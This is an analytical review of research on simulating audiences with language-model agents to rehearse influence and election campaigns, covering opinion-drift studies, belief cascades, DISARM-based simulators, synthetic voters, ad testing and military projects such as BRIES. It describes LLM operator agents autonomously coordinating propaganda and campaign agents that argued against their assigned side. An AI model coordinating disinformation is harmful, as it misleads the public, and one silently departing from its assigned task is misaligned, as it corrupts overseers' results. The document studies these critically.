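IO Factory uses a formula to determine how agents' beliefs change. Most other simulators prompt a language model with what the agent has read and have it generate the agent's new opinion. This avoids an arbitrary formula, but the simulation is realistic only if the model responds to social influence as people do.

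*The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study, had one agent try to persuade a sceptical one using various types of argument. It concluded that these simple dialogues share several features with human ones, despite some discrepancies, and that the models could simulate human opinion dynamics.

Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*. They first compared agents with political personas to human benchmark data. The agents had roughly the right partisan leanings, but members of the same group were too alike and reproduced ideological stereotypes. The researchers then gave agents different personalities and ran 1,080 structured dialogues to see which rhetorical strategies persuaded them. The patterns broadly matched theory, but the agents changed their beliefs more than people do.

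Al Ali and colleagues suggest that training models to be engaging makes them too responsive. If so, the problem could be worse in a network, because an agent that is persuaded too easily then passes its new opinion on to others. The dialogues were not a test of how opinions spread through a population, so they cannot confirm this.

The most direct evidence on groups comes from DEBATE, a benchmark built from multi-round human discussions of more than 100 topics. Groups of agents playing the participants converged more than the human groups had, according to *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026). Earlier work by the DEBATE research group, led by Yun-Shiuan Chuang, found that networked agents tend to agree on the scientifically accurate answer unless their instructions include a human failing such as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already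 believes.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) provides some evidence in favor of such simulations. It describes OpinioNet, a simulator in which agents represent ideological communities and respond to outside events as well as to one another. OpinioNet followed real opinion trends on social media more closely than three classical mathematical models did. Those models reduce each opinion to a number and ignore what people say, so beating them is a modest achievement. Following a trend also doesn't show that OpinioNet can predict how a campaign would change it.

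Comparisons like these are still unusual. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in the field, in which many studies check only whether raters find the output plausible or whether overall statistics look right. A simulation can pass both tests and still respond to a campaign differently than real users would.

### Opinions that change with no campaign

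Nasim and Fay tested what happens to a simulated population that nobody is trying to influence. Each of their 30 agents followed four others. In every round, an agent read what those four had written about a claim and rewrote its own short opinion. A separate model later placed each opinion on a scale from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance). The starting mix of attitudes was the same for all eight claims, which ranged from clearly false to well supported.

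Over 33 rounds without a campaign, the agents' average acceptance of the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism fell by 0.15, while their acceptance of the claim that vaccination has substantially reduced child deaths worldwide rose by 0.15. The agents moved towards what the evidence supports, presumably because the underlying model had learned it in training.

Anyone who judges a campaign only by comparing opinions before and after it will mistake this drift for success or failure. When two campaigns competed over the MMR claim, drift accounted for about two-fifths of the total change.

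IO Factory's matched runs deal with this problem, and Nasim and Fay also subtract the drift. But even after the subtraction, the effects of their campaigns depended on whether the claim was true. A campaign assigned to argue against the claim about child deaths raised acceptance of it by 0.21.

Part of the explanation is that the campaign agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, did not always argue for their assigned side. On the MMR claim, 97% of the messages from the agent assigned to defend it argued that it was false. On the claim about child deaths, 58% of the messages from the agent assigned to attack it supported it. A researcher who had not read the messages would have concluded that anti-vaccine campaigns backfire, even though the agents had run hardly any.

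The audience resisted false claims as well. The campaign agents did argue their assigned sides of the claim that approved genetically modified foods pose distinctive health risks, which Nasim and Fay class as mostly false. The campaign for the claim gained some ground in the first few rounds but had lost it by the end, while the campaign against the claim had a lasting effect. This fits Farr and colleagues' finding that simulated people tend to be too good at spotting falsehoods. A propagandist who rehearsed a false rumour on such a population might underestimate how well it would work on real people, and a health agency might overestimate how well its correction would work.

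Opinions also became more alike on every claim. Without any campaign, their variance fell by between 29% and 45%. When Nasim and Fay let the agents choose their own opening opinions in a pilot, every agent hedged, so the researchers had to assign attitudes to create disagreement.

In Nasim and Fay's simulation, campaigns made the agents even more alike on all eight claims. In IO Factory, civilians' beliefs were more spread out with a campaign than without one (2.00 with and 1.91 without in the Russia and insects design, 4.71 and 3.87 in the institutions design). Whether a campaign is predicted to divide a population can therefore depend on the software. Differences in how the simulators update beliefs probably explain much of this disagreement. Nasim and Fay's agents read an argument and revise their text, and those furthest from the argument move most. IO Factory's rule does not depend on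 a civilian's current belief, so civilians who see more posts or trust the source more can move away from the rest.

Advice about timing also depends on the software. Nasim and Fay gave two rival campaigns equal budgets, to spend early, late or evenly. They replayed the same deliveries on a simpler population, where each member's opinion is a number instead of text. In the simpler population, both sides did best by spending late. Among the language-model agents, no pair of schedules was stable, because the side arguing for the claim gained most when the two sides spent at different times, while its rival generally did better by matching its schedule. Estimates for most combinations come from only eight runs, and neither population has been shown to resemble people.

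Nasim and Fay did not compare any of these movements with human data. A model scored the opinions, and a second model's scores correlated closely with the first's (0.93), but no person checked the scores. Nasim and Fay present the results as facts about artificial populations.

### Belief cascades

A campaign gains most when its audience starts spreading the message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measured this in 4,400 runs with four models from OpenAI and Google. The agents occupied five networks of 18 to 42 accounts, copied from real Twitter connections. In each run, one persuader spent ten rounds arguing for a policy statement, and in half the runs a second persuader argued against it. After each round, the researchers measured every other agent's belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

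With a single persuader and GPT-4o as the model, 53.4% of the agents ended up in favour after moving at least 0.10 in that direction. With two competing persuaders, average opinion ended close to the answer the model gave when asked about the statement with no network or persona. In a rehearsal of an election or other two-sided contest, the model's default answer on the issue could therefore affect the result more than the quality of either campaign.

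When two persuaders competed, agents who saw more of one side's posts tended to move towards that side. Over a whole run, about 50 such exposures corresponded to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter or 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent, depending on the model. Agents also influenced one another by relaying posts, but less than the persuaders did with their own posts. Relays corresponded to a total shift of 0.015 to 0.053 for the opponent, and for the supporter their effect was clear in only two of the four models.

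The results for a single persuader are harder to interpret. Most agents moved, but those who saw more of the persuader's posts did not move further. The first few posts may have had all the effect, or some agents may have drifted the same way anyway, as they did in Nasim and Fay's population. A run with no persuader would help separate these explanations, but the 4,400 runs did not include one.

The design may also have strengthened the cascades, because each agent's instructions described it according to its latest belief score. An agent that scored slightly more favourable in one round could therefore receive a more favourable description in the next, and act on it. Starting beliefs also depended on how close an agent was to a persuader in the network, so the effects of position and prior opinion are hard to separate.

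Only the structure of the networks came from human data. The researchers discarded the Twitter users' identities and posts, and they state that they did not validate the results against human persuasion. Using real connections makes the routes between accounts realistic, but it cannot show whether a message sent along them would persuade a person.

### Simulators built on the DISARM catalogue

Analysts use DISARM, a public catalogue of disinformation tactics and techniques, to describe campaigns in common terms. A group at the University of Murcia in Spain has turned parts of it into software. *Agent-based simulation of online social networks and disinformation* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which accounts read, post, reply and share according to fixed probabilities, and a language model is used only to write the text. The group designed the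 simulator to connect to other tools, including the "info ranges" that a NATO centre introduced for training.

The researchers checked the simulation's realism in three ways. The simulated networks had features that earlier research had found on real platforms, such as sparse connections between accounts. The mix of activity also looked realistic, with most accounts mainly reading and a few producing much of the content. But the researchers had used studies of real users to set the probabilities, so this result partly reflects their inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated 200 posts 4.41 out of 5 for naturalness. A related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written the posts, and no people rated them.

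Buitrago López and colleagues summarise a study that compared Chirper.ai, a network of more than 65,000 agents, with Mastodon, a network of people. The agents wrote longer messages, disclosed more about themselves and often mentioned accounts that did not exist. They also engaged more with abusive content, and their network was less tightly clustered. Clustering affects how often someone hears the same story from several friends, so a message might well spread differently in the two networks.

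The Murcia group then used its simulator to test campaigns in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026). Hostile accounts made up between 0% and 45% of a network of 1,000. In three separate sets of runs, these accounts introduced a new story, amplified a popular one or argued against a popular one. The researchers asked the language model about each agent's beliefs before the campaign and at four points during it, giving the model the agent's persona and the posts the agent had read so far.

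Accounts that amplified a popular story typically reached more than 80% of the other agents, even when they made up only 4% of the network, but they added little to a belief that was already growing. Accounts that argued against a popular story also reached nearly everyone, and they reversed the trend in belief. A new story reached most of the network only when there were many hostile accounts. These differences cannot be attributed to tactics alone, because each tactic was used on a different subject: immigration for the new story, relations between China, Europe and the United States for amplification, and the war in Ukraine for the counter-argument.

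Here too, beliefs moved without any hostile accounts. Agreement with the immigration story fell, while agreement with the two popular stories grew. The Murcia group used different software and larger networks than Nasim and Fay, so the drift in Nasim and Fay's study is less likely to have been a quirk of their set-up.

The group's main score for belief change also misses changes that affect all of an agent's answers in the same proportion. It converts the agent's answers to five questions into shares that add up to one, then measures how far those shares have changed. If an agent's agreement fell from 0.8 to 0.4 on all five questions, each answer would still be a fifth of the total, and the score would be zero. The group's graphs of average agreement avoid this problem, so they are the better guide to what happened. The group did not compare either measure with the beliefs of real people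 who had read the same posts.

Other simulations differ from social media in how messages travel. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten news articles along chains of 30 agents, each of which rewrote the text in the style of its persona. They then checked how many of ten factual questions could still be answered correctly from each version. In chains of mixed personas, 85% of cases reached the level they call "propaganda", compared with 31% when every agent in a chain had the same persona.

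The label is misleading because it applies whenever more than three answers, on average, are missing or wrong. A chain that only shortened the article at each step could qualify. Real users also pass on a lot of content without rewriting it. Research that the Murcia group used to set its probabilities found that retweets made up more than half of users' actions on Twitter. Maurya and colleagues had no human chains for comparison and advise marketing teams to validate such simulations against human data before relying on them.

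### Agents that coordinate with one another

Simulations can also model the operators who run a campaign, which raises a different question of realism. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, a project led from the University of Southern California (USC), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied how agents cooperate when they share a campaign goal. They built a network modelled on X with 10 operators and 40 ordinary users, and later repeated the work with 500 agents (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*). The operators had to promote a fictitious candidate and spread a hashtag.

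The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they held regular strategy sessions and voted on a plan. Operators who knew their teammates coordinated almost as much as those who held strategy sessions. The operators amplified one another's posts, settled on the same talking points and reused content that had done well.

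These comparisons were between groups of agents, and the finding does not show that the campaign would persuade anyone. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stressed that the study was only a simulation, but said it showed that automated coordination is already technically possible.

Both statements are reasonable, because only the 40 ordinary users stand in for people. Their reactions need checking against human ones. The operators in a real automated campaign would be language models too, so the simulated operators' behaviour is direct evidence of what such software can do. That evidence is still limited, because operators on a real platform would face moderation and unpredictable replies, and they might coordinate less well or give themselves away.

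## Simulated voters in election campaigns, 1960 to 2026

Political campaigns used simulated audiences decades before language models existed. In 1959, Ed Greenfield, a New York advertising man, founded the Simulmatics Corporation to use computers to predict how Americans would react to a candidate's moves. His consulting firm had worked on Adlai Stevenson's failed presidential campaign in 1956, and he wanted to give the Democrats an advantage over Richard Nixon in 1960.

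### The electorate on punch cards

Greenfield recruited social scientists, including the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool of MIT and the psychologist Robert Abelson of Yale. According to *All the King's Data*, by the historian Jill Lepore (2020), they gathered election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952, sorted voters into 480 types and grouped political issues into 52 clusters. One type, according to Digital Trends, was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". The surveys came from the polling firms Gallup and Roper and covered more than 100,000 people, or about 200 per type on average.

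To simulate an event, the researchers decided which types of voter it would move and by how much, then added up the effects in each state, weighted by each type's share of the state's voters. Suppose that an open argument about John F. Kennedy's Catholicism makes him lose 10% of Protestant Democrats but gain 15% of Catholic Republicans (invented figures). In a state where each group makes up 20% of voters, he loses 2 percentage points and gains 3. In a state with 40% Protestant Democrats and 5% Catholic Republicans, he loses 4 points and gains 0.75.

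The state totals mattered because the winner of a state normally takes all its electoral votes. Greenfield and Pool gave the example of a strong civil rights speech, which might lose the Democrats 2% to 3% of the vote in southern states they would carry anyway but gain them half a percent in a crucial northern state.

Unlike a language model, the program could not read a speech, so the researchers had to translate it into issues and assumptions about who would care. But the starting opinions of each type came from real people's answers.

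The company's first commission, from an arm of the Democratic National Committee, concerned the Black vote and cost nearly $600,000 in 2020 money. Lepore reports that the historian Arthur Schlesinger, asked for his opinion, disliked the idea that "a man shouldn't say something until it is cleared with the machine" but did not want to obstruct science.

Kennedy's campaign wanted to know whether his religion was a problem. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) quotes the answer that "the net worst has been done", meaning that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he would lose over his religion. The company advised him not to play down his Catholicism and to take a stronger position on civil rights. It claimed that this advice helped him win, according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*.

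Pool and Abelson later reported a correlation of 0.82 between the simulated and actual Kennedy vote across states. *Election Simulation* (1965), a review of the book they wrote with Samuel Popkin, adds that giving more weight to states with more electoral votes does not substantially change the results. The correlation was good for a model built on old surveys, but it is weak evidence for the advice. States tend to keep their political leanings from one election to the next, so a model can rank them well without correctly predicting how voters would respond to a speech about religion.

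Kennedy may have won in 1960 for reasons other than the company's reports, and nobody can rerun the election without them to check. In a review of Lepore's book, the historians' society S-USIH says only that Simulmatics became famous by "seeming to help" Kennedy. The company's later record does little to support its claim. According to a trade review on the Barnes & Noble website, its work for the *New York Times* on the 1962 elections ended in a shambles, and Lyndon Johnson's campaign turned it down in 1964. The company closed in 1970.

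A more lasting problem, as Abelson (1978) himself observed, is that the issues that change votes keep changing. He and Pool had tried to define issue clusters that would stay relevant, but few people in 1970 would have expected trust in government to be a major issue in 1976. A language model has the same difficulty with any controversy that arose after its training, unless the campaign gives it the news.

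### Synthetic voters in the 2026 midterms

Companies now sell simulated voters as "synthetic voters" or "synthetic respondents". The clearest account of their use in the 2026 US midterms, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026), names two tools that Republicans were using. Aaru creates pools of agents that imitate the voters of an area. Campaigns can poll the agents about a candidate or an issue, and can test advertisements by predicting how voters would respond. MiroFish uses polling data and news stories to forecast how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, might affect what voters do.

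Republicans who had used Aaru told Axios that it was much faster and cheaper than polling and did a good job of designing what an area's electorate looks like. The last point concerns the mix of people in the simulation, which can have the right proportions of young renters and retired farmers even if they react to an advertisement differently from real ones.

Democrats were more cautious. Their national committee barred staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. In a survey of political consultants, 64% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats said they used AI daily, but these figures cover all uses of AI, most of which probably didn't involve simulated voters.

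The public record therefore shows that Republican campaigns bought and used these tools, but not whether a simulation changed what any candidate said or broadcast. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) says the most important uses of AI in 2026 may not become known until 2027 or later. It notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising.

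Some strategists in both parties expect the real change in 2028. *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports on a Harvard event with Doug Sosnik, a longtime adviser to Democrats, and Sara Fagen, political director in George W. Bush's White House. They predicted that polling firms would build synthetic groups to test messages, especially for voters who avoid politics or are hard to reach by phone. Simulating these voters is the most attractive use because polling them is slow and expensive, but it is also the hardest to check because confirming the simulated answers requires reaching the same people.

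The market for these tools leans Republican, but one concern about AI-generated opinion data is that models have more trouble representing Republican views than Democratic ones. Allen Porter's *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article for the campaign industry, cites a Pew Research Center summary that includes this concern.

Porter does not reject synthetic respondents altogether, but he worries that their answers sound reasonable. A campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate will get a coherent account within minutes, and won't be able to tell from reading it that no voter was involved. An absurd answer would do less damage because the manager would ignore it.

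### Vendors' claims and independent tests

Vendors tend to advertise a single accuracy figure. FishDog's *What Texas Voters Really Want in 2026* presents a study of simulated Texans and says the accounting firm EY found a 95% correlation between the company's personas and traditional research. The same page calls its respondents "real American voters" and, a few words later, "synthetic personas".

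Even if the 95% figure is correct, the personas may only be reproducing how common different opinions are, such as more people worrying about prices than about zoning. Matching those proportions would not show that the personas can rank rival advertisements, a task on which GPT-4 did much worse than on mixed experiments.

AnthroSim's *For Political Organizations & Policy Teams* offers simulated town halls where a politician can find out which positions provoke opposition, in what the company calls a "zero-risk environment". The rehearsal may carry little risk, but a politician who takes a bad position to a real town hall because it did well in the simulation is worse off than one who never rehearsed.

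During the 2024 British general election, the polling company Ipsos gave five AI personas manifestos, news summaries and statements by local candidates, and asked how they would vote. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that after reading the local statements, four of the five preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. It also warns that personas cannot fully replicate human decisions. Real voters rarely change sides so easily, and the result is consistent with other evidence that simulated people overreact to what they read.

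Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* reports that three of the five personas voted for the candidate who won their constituency, and takes this as a sign that they mirrored real voting patterns. Five votes are far too few to show that. Picking the winner is also the wrong test, because many real voters choose a losing candidate, so the personas might have been less realistic if all five had picked the winner.

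Independent tests have found large errors, though mostly in older models:

- The data journalist G. Elliott Morris compared AI respondents with a real poll on questions such as approval of President Trump. Futurism reports that the best model, GPT-4o-mini, was off by 4 points and the worst by 23. Errors were larger for smaller groups, such as Black and Asian Americans.
- Porter cites a study that used AI-generated answers to repeat analyses of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Of the relationships between variables that it estimated, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of these pointed in the opposite direction. That is about 15% of all the relationships tested. Results also changed after an update to the model.
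- A Chilean study, which Porter cites as evidence on the other side, got excellent results for some questions about trust, but accuracy varied widely between questions and groups.

An error of 4 points would be respectable for a small poll, but it is too large to tell a campaign whether its candidate is slightly ahead or slightly behind. These tests used general language models, so a vendor could fairly object that its own product is newer and makes better use of voter data. To support that objection, the vendor would need to publish forecasts for a set of advertisements before anyone tests the advertisements on people, then report all the results. An overall correlation with unspecified "traditional research" does not support it.

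### When a party may rely on a simulated focus group

A political focus group usually brings together six to ten people to discuss an issue or a message with a moderator. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose rules for when a party may use a simulated group instead, starting with what the party wants to learn.

Novelli and colleagues argue that a campaign needs human participants if it wants to understand how voters make sense of politics. The evidence is in how participants interact, including who interrupts, who falls silent, and how someone defends an opinion when challenged. Language models tend to agree too readily, drift away from their assigned personas and underrepresent minority views. Novelli and colleagues describe one experiment in which simulated participants kept repeating the same opinions and soon stopped producing new ideas.

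If the party only wants to compare versions of a message or see how one might hold up under attack, simulation is acceptable, with stricter conditions as the consequences grow.

| What the party will do with the result | What Novelli and colleagues require |
|---|---|
| Learn internally, with no outside effect | Personas from a prompt alone are enough |
| Make limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas built on real voter data, preferably corrected by a quick check with people |
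| Buy advertising or target voters | A check with people is compulsory, and real focus groups or experiments must support the final decision |
| Understand how voters think, at any level of risk | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |

In their example, an invented party has three messages for swing voters. Simulated groups rank message A first and B second, and respond weakly to C. The party drops C and tests A and B on three live groups, where B gets the strongest emotional response. It then simulates an opponent's attacks on B, finds the message vulnerable on cost, rewrites it and tests it on one more live group before buying advertising.

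Under the rule that simulation may narrow the options but only people may approve one, no voter ever sees message C. If the simulation underrated it, the party will never find out, because the later checks cover only the surviving messages. A better procedure would also send one or two of the rejected messages, chosen at random, to the human test. Over time, the party would learn how often it rejects good messages because of the simulation.

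The last step also has a weakness. A live focus group can reveal that a phrase is confusing or offensive, but it cannot measure whether a message changes votes, because it has no control group and its participants influence one another. Novelli and colleagues allow either a focus group or an experiment before a high-stakes decision, but an experiment should be required for choosing between finished advertisements.

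Novelli and colleagues also worry that staff in a party that simulates routinely will gradually lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, because under time pressure they will use the tool that gives results within hours. They consider three objections. To critics who might compare this fear to old fears about calculators, they reply that judging whether a group's agreement is sincere takes practice, which a party cannot acquire in the middle of a crisis. To the suggestion that a party could keep experienced researchers on the payroll, they reply that this is not enough if nobody consults those researchers. They largely concede the third objection, that a party that has never been able to afford focus groups might gain from a cheap substitute.

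A party faction that dislikes a result may be tempted to rerun the simulation with slightly different personas until it gets one it prefers, since each attempt costs almost nothing. Novelli and colleagues therefore want a record of how each simulation was designed, and want one team to commission it and another to interpret it.

They would ban three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, choosing messages that discourage particular groups from voting, and refining disinformation. They admit that someone would have to enforce these bans. The first would also be hard to apply, because the voters a campaign most wants to persuade often supported the other party last time, and most campaigns criticise their opponents.

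Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, doubts that human focus groups are a sound standard. She told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that they have always left out the poor and the rich and included too many white, educated, middle-class people. But she thinks AI is even further removed from the public, because it learns from the small part of the population that posts online. Her main fear is that politicians will mistake simulated opinion for real opinion and repeat it to the public, who may then believe it is what other people think.

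### What testing advertisements on people is worth

Campaigns can already test advertisements on people, which is a better way to choose them than simulating voters, and a large archive of these tests shows how much campaigns gain. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had every relevant experiment, so campaigns could not hide their failures. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, but the academics among them analysed the data independently. Luke Hewitt also worked on the GPT-4 forecasts of survey experiments.

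Each respondent watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, such as one on texting while driving, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The table shows the effects in points on a 100-point scale. The last column gives the spread that remains after removing sampling error.

| Elections | Respondents per advertisement | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects |
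|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The differences in effect between advertisements are tiny in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. Across the three sets of elections, the standard deviation is about half the average, so an advertisement 50% more effective than average is not unusual.

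Campaigners cannot identify those advertisements from experience or theory. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each advertisement for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features that academics or campaign staff think matter. Only one of their 39 comparisons showed a consistent, statistically significant association between a feature and persuasion across elections. "Pushier" advertisements raised a candidate's favourability more in both sets of 2020 elections, but they had no such advantage for vote choice.

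This is a problem for simulated voters too, because language models learn what persuades people from past text, and what worked in one election often did not work in the next. Models may draw on information that these coded features miss, but a campaign should not assume that a model's good record on older experiments will hold in a new race.

To estimate the value of testing, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign. They assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per vote gained, that making an advertisement costs $15,000 and that each test respondent costs $2.50. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements. With this strategy, a $1 million campaign gained 1,581 more votes than the about 5,000 it would have gained without testing, and a $5 million campaign gained 15,197 more than the about 25,000 it would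 have gained.

A similar calculation shows how good a simulated audience would have to be to compete. If true effects follow a bell curve, the best of five advertisements is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 better. A test that is less than perfect captures a share of that gain equal to its correlation (ρ) with the true effects:

expected improvement over an average advertisement = ρ × k × 0.51

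Here k is 1.16 or 2.25, and 0.51 is the standard deviation as a share of the average effect.

| Correlation with true effects | Choosing from 5 | Choosing from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (perfect test) | 59% | 115% |
| 0.47 | 28% | 54% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 11% |

The middle row uses GPT-4's correlation for rival messages in survey experiments. At that correlation, a simulated audience choosing from 50 scripts would do nearly as well as a perfect human test choosing from five. This is the best argument for synthetic voters, because making 50 finished advertisements would cost $750,000, while running 50 scripts through a model costs almost nothing. But the argument assumes that the scripts differ as much as the advertisements in the archive did, and that the correlation holds for professional political advertising. If the true correlation is 0.10, testing ten times as many scripts barely helps. The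 vendors' published claims do not show which row their products belong in.

Tests on people also have errors. If a yes-or-no question splits people evenly and each of two groups has 717 people, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 50 × √(2/717), or about 2.6 points. That is several times the spread in effect between presidential advertisements. A finer answer scale and adjustment for people's existing views reduce this error, but a presidential campaign still needs very large samples to find its best advertisement.

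To estimate votes gained, Hewitt and colleagues also assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and election day, so that the one that does best in the test also does best on air. They consider this plausible, partly because O'Keefe found that messages rank similarly whether measured by survey outcomes or behaviour, but nobody has properly tested the assumption for political advertising.

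Campaigns still seem to be running tests on people. Swayable worked in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. Its *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* says the company ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

Hewitt and colleagues worry that experiments increase the influence of money, since rich campaigns can afford better tests and then show the winning advertisement to more people. Cheap simulated voters could reduce the first advantage if they worked well enough, but not the second. An advertisement that is 28% better brings in about 1,400 extra votes for a campaign that spends $1 million showing it, and about 7,000 for one that spends $5 million.

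## Military planners and hostile states

Governments also run influence campaigns, and they keep much of the work secret, so writers of public accounts can easily confuse what a government wants with what it has. The evidence falls into four grades: a stated wish, which is an official request for a capability; a funded project, which a government has paid someone to develop; a working system, which has carried out the whole task in a test; and a confirmed use, in which planners have rehearsed a real campaign with the system. The clearest stated wish and the clearest funded project for simulated audiences are both American, and neither has led to a publicly confirmed use.

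### What US Special Operations Command wants to buy

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees America's special forces, keeps a list of technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reports that the list includes teams of language-model agents for military information support operations (MISO), the official name for psychological operations. The agents would write messages for foreign audiences and test campaigns "against agent‐based replicas of individuals and groups". SOCOM also wants "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which planners could try out scenarios.

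In an earlier list, SOCOM asked for ways to collect data from internet-connected devices abroad and work out what messaging "might be popular and accepted", according to The Blaze's *US Special Forces to use 'deep fake' disinformation propaganda to 'influence operations'*. The newer list adds simulated copies of the audience to experiment on. Both lists describe what SOCOM wants and don't show that any supplier can provide it.

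William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale. His argument supports using AI to write replies quickly more than using it to simulate readers. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, warned that staff trying to understand a complex and little-studied country may rely heavily on a model that produces the answers they already want. This concern applies directly to rehearsal, and the poor predictions of small language models in the 62-country climate experiment give it some support.

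Even an accurate rehearsal would measure only the effects that planners chose to test. In 2024, Reuters revealed that the Pentagon had secretly spread posts calling China's Sinovac vaccine fake, because it feared that the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to China. Planners could have used a simulated audience to find the posts that put the most people off vaccination, but the simulation would not have predicted the resulting illness, or the embarrassment when the campaign became public, unless someone had thought to include them.

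### BRIES, a rehearsal system for planners

The best-documented attempt to build something like this is BRIES (Building Resilient Information Ecosystems). Aptima, an American defence contractor, develops it, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on it. In *Who we serve*, Aptima offers the system to psychological operations planners as a way to test messages before using them.

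Svitlana Volkova, the company's chief of AI, describes five stages in an abstract for the 2026 MODSIM World conference (Volkova, in *Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment*):

1. The developers create agents with psychological profiles, cultural backgrounds, biases and platform habits, and fine-tune them on real social media posts, surveys and other data.
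2. The software drafts messages to suit the planner's goal and target audience.
3. Some agents distort the messages, detect the distortions and rewrite the text to resist them, while others play the individuals and communities who receive it.
4. Assessment tools record how this population responds when an adversary's story is also circulating.
5. Planners look at changes in opinion, emotion, engagement and spread, then revise the strategy.

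To support the US Indo-Pacific Command, Volkova and her team fine-tune agents on open data from the Philippines, China and Taiwan. The agents are meant to react to diplomatic signals, military posturing and economic pressure as well as messages. Planners could then test strategies "before deployment", including "gray-zone" strategies, which use hostile acts short of war. The abstract does not report that the command has bought BRIES or planned anything with it.

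### Teaching agents what a community accepts

Volkova argues that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model how a community talks but not what it values. Her remedy, which the abstract calls MAPLE, appears under another name in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026). The method assumes that a community reveals its preferences through the posts it answers, shares and leaves up.

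The software first turns each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. For a new conversation, it finds the 150 most similar past ones and looks at the replies that the community accepted there. It then scores a candidate reply by how closely those accepted replies surround it:

score = log [ (1/k) Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²) ]

Here k is the number of accepted replies, dⱼ is the distance from the candidate to accepted reply j, and σ sets how fast a reply's influence fades with distance. Suppose there are three accepted replies and σ is 1. The average inside the brackets is 0.70 for a candidate at distances 0.5, 1 and 1, and 0.09 for one at distances 2, 2 and 3. The method treats the first candidate as the one the community prefers and trains the model to favour it over the second, without anyone having to label examples.

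Gerard and Volkova checked the score against votes in seven Reddit forums. It matched users' preferences in 57% to 72% of pairs of replies, compared with 65% to 80% for a model trained on human preferences. They then trained a small model on posts about the war in Ukraine from VK, a Russian social network. Three language models compared its replies with those of an ordinary fine-tuned model, judging relevance and how authentic they sounded, and chose its replies 55.3% of the time. Experts rated 50 examples from each community, and their ratings broadly agreed with the model judges'.

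That is a modest gain in sounding like a member of the community. It is little evidence that the agent responds to persuasion as a member would, because an agent can write a convincing VK comment and still change its stated view when a real user would not.

Gerard and Volkova say that their method should not replace human supervision in communities that are polarised or changing rapidly, and that without safeguards it is an analytical tool that is not ready for deployment. Public argument over Taiwan's future is surely polarised. They also warn that coordinated accounts can distort what a community appears to accept. This is a serious weakness for BRIES, because an adversary that floods Taiwanese or Philippine platforms with fake accounts would also shape the agents that planners use to prepare a response. Censors remove posts from Chinese platforms, so agents trained on the remaining posts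 may learn what people can safely say more than what they think.

### What the validation leaves out

The abstract reports validation only on text about Ukraine and Russia, from Telegram, X and VK. Volkova plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map, where the agents' replies lay closer to real posts after the extra training than after fine-tuning alone. But the training rewards this closeness, so the result mainly shows that the training worked. The abstract gives no results for the Philippines, China or Taiwan, and it does not compare simulated changes of opinion with real ones.

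Tests of the message-rewriting part have a similar gap. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) had language models look for 23 manipulative techniques in an existing set of machine-written texts and rewrite the texts to remove them. They did not run the agent that writes attacks. They used software, not human readers, to score the results on qualities such as emotion, sentiment and moral language.

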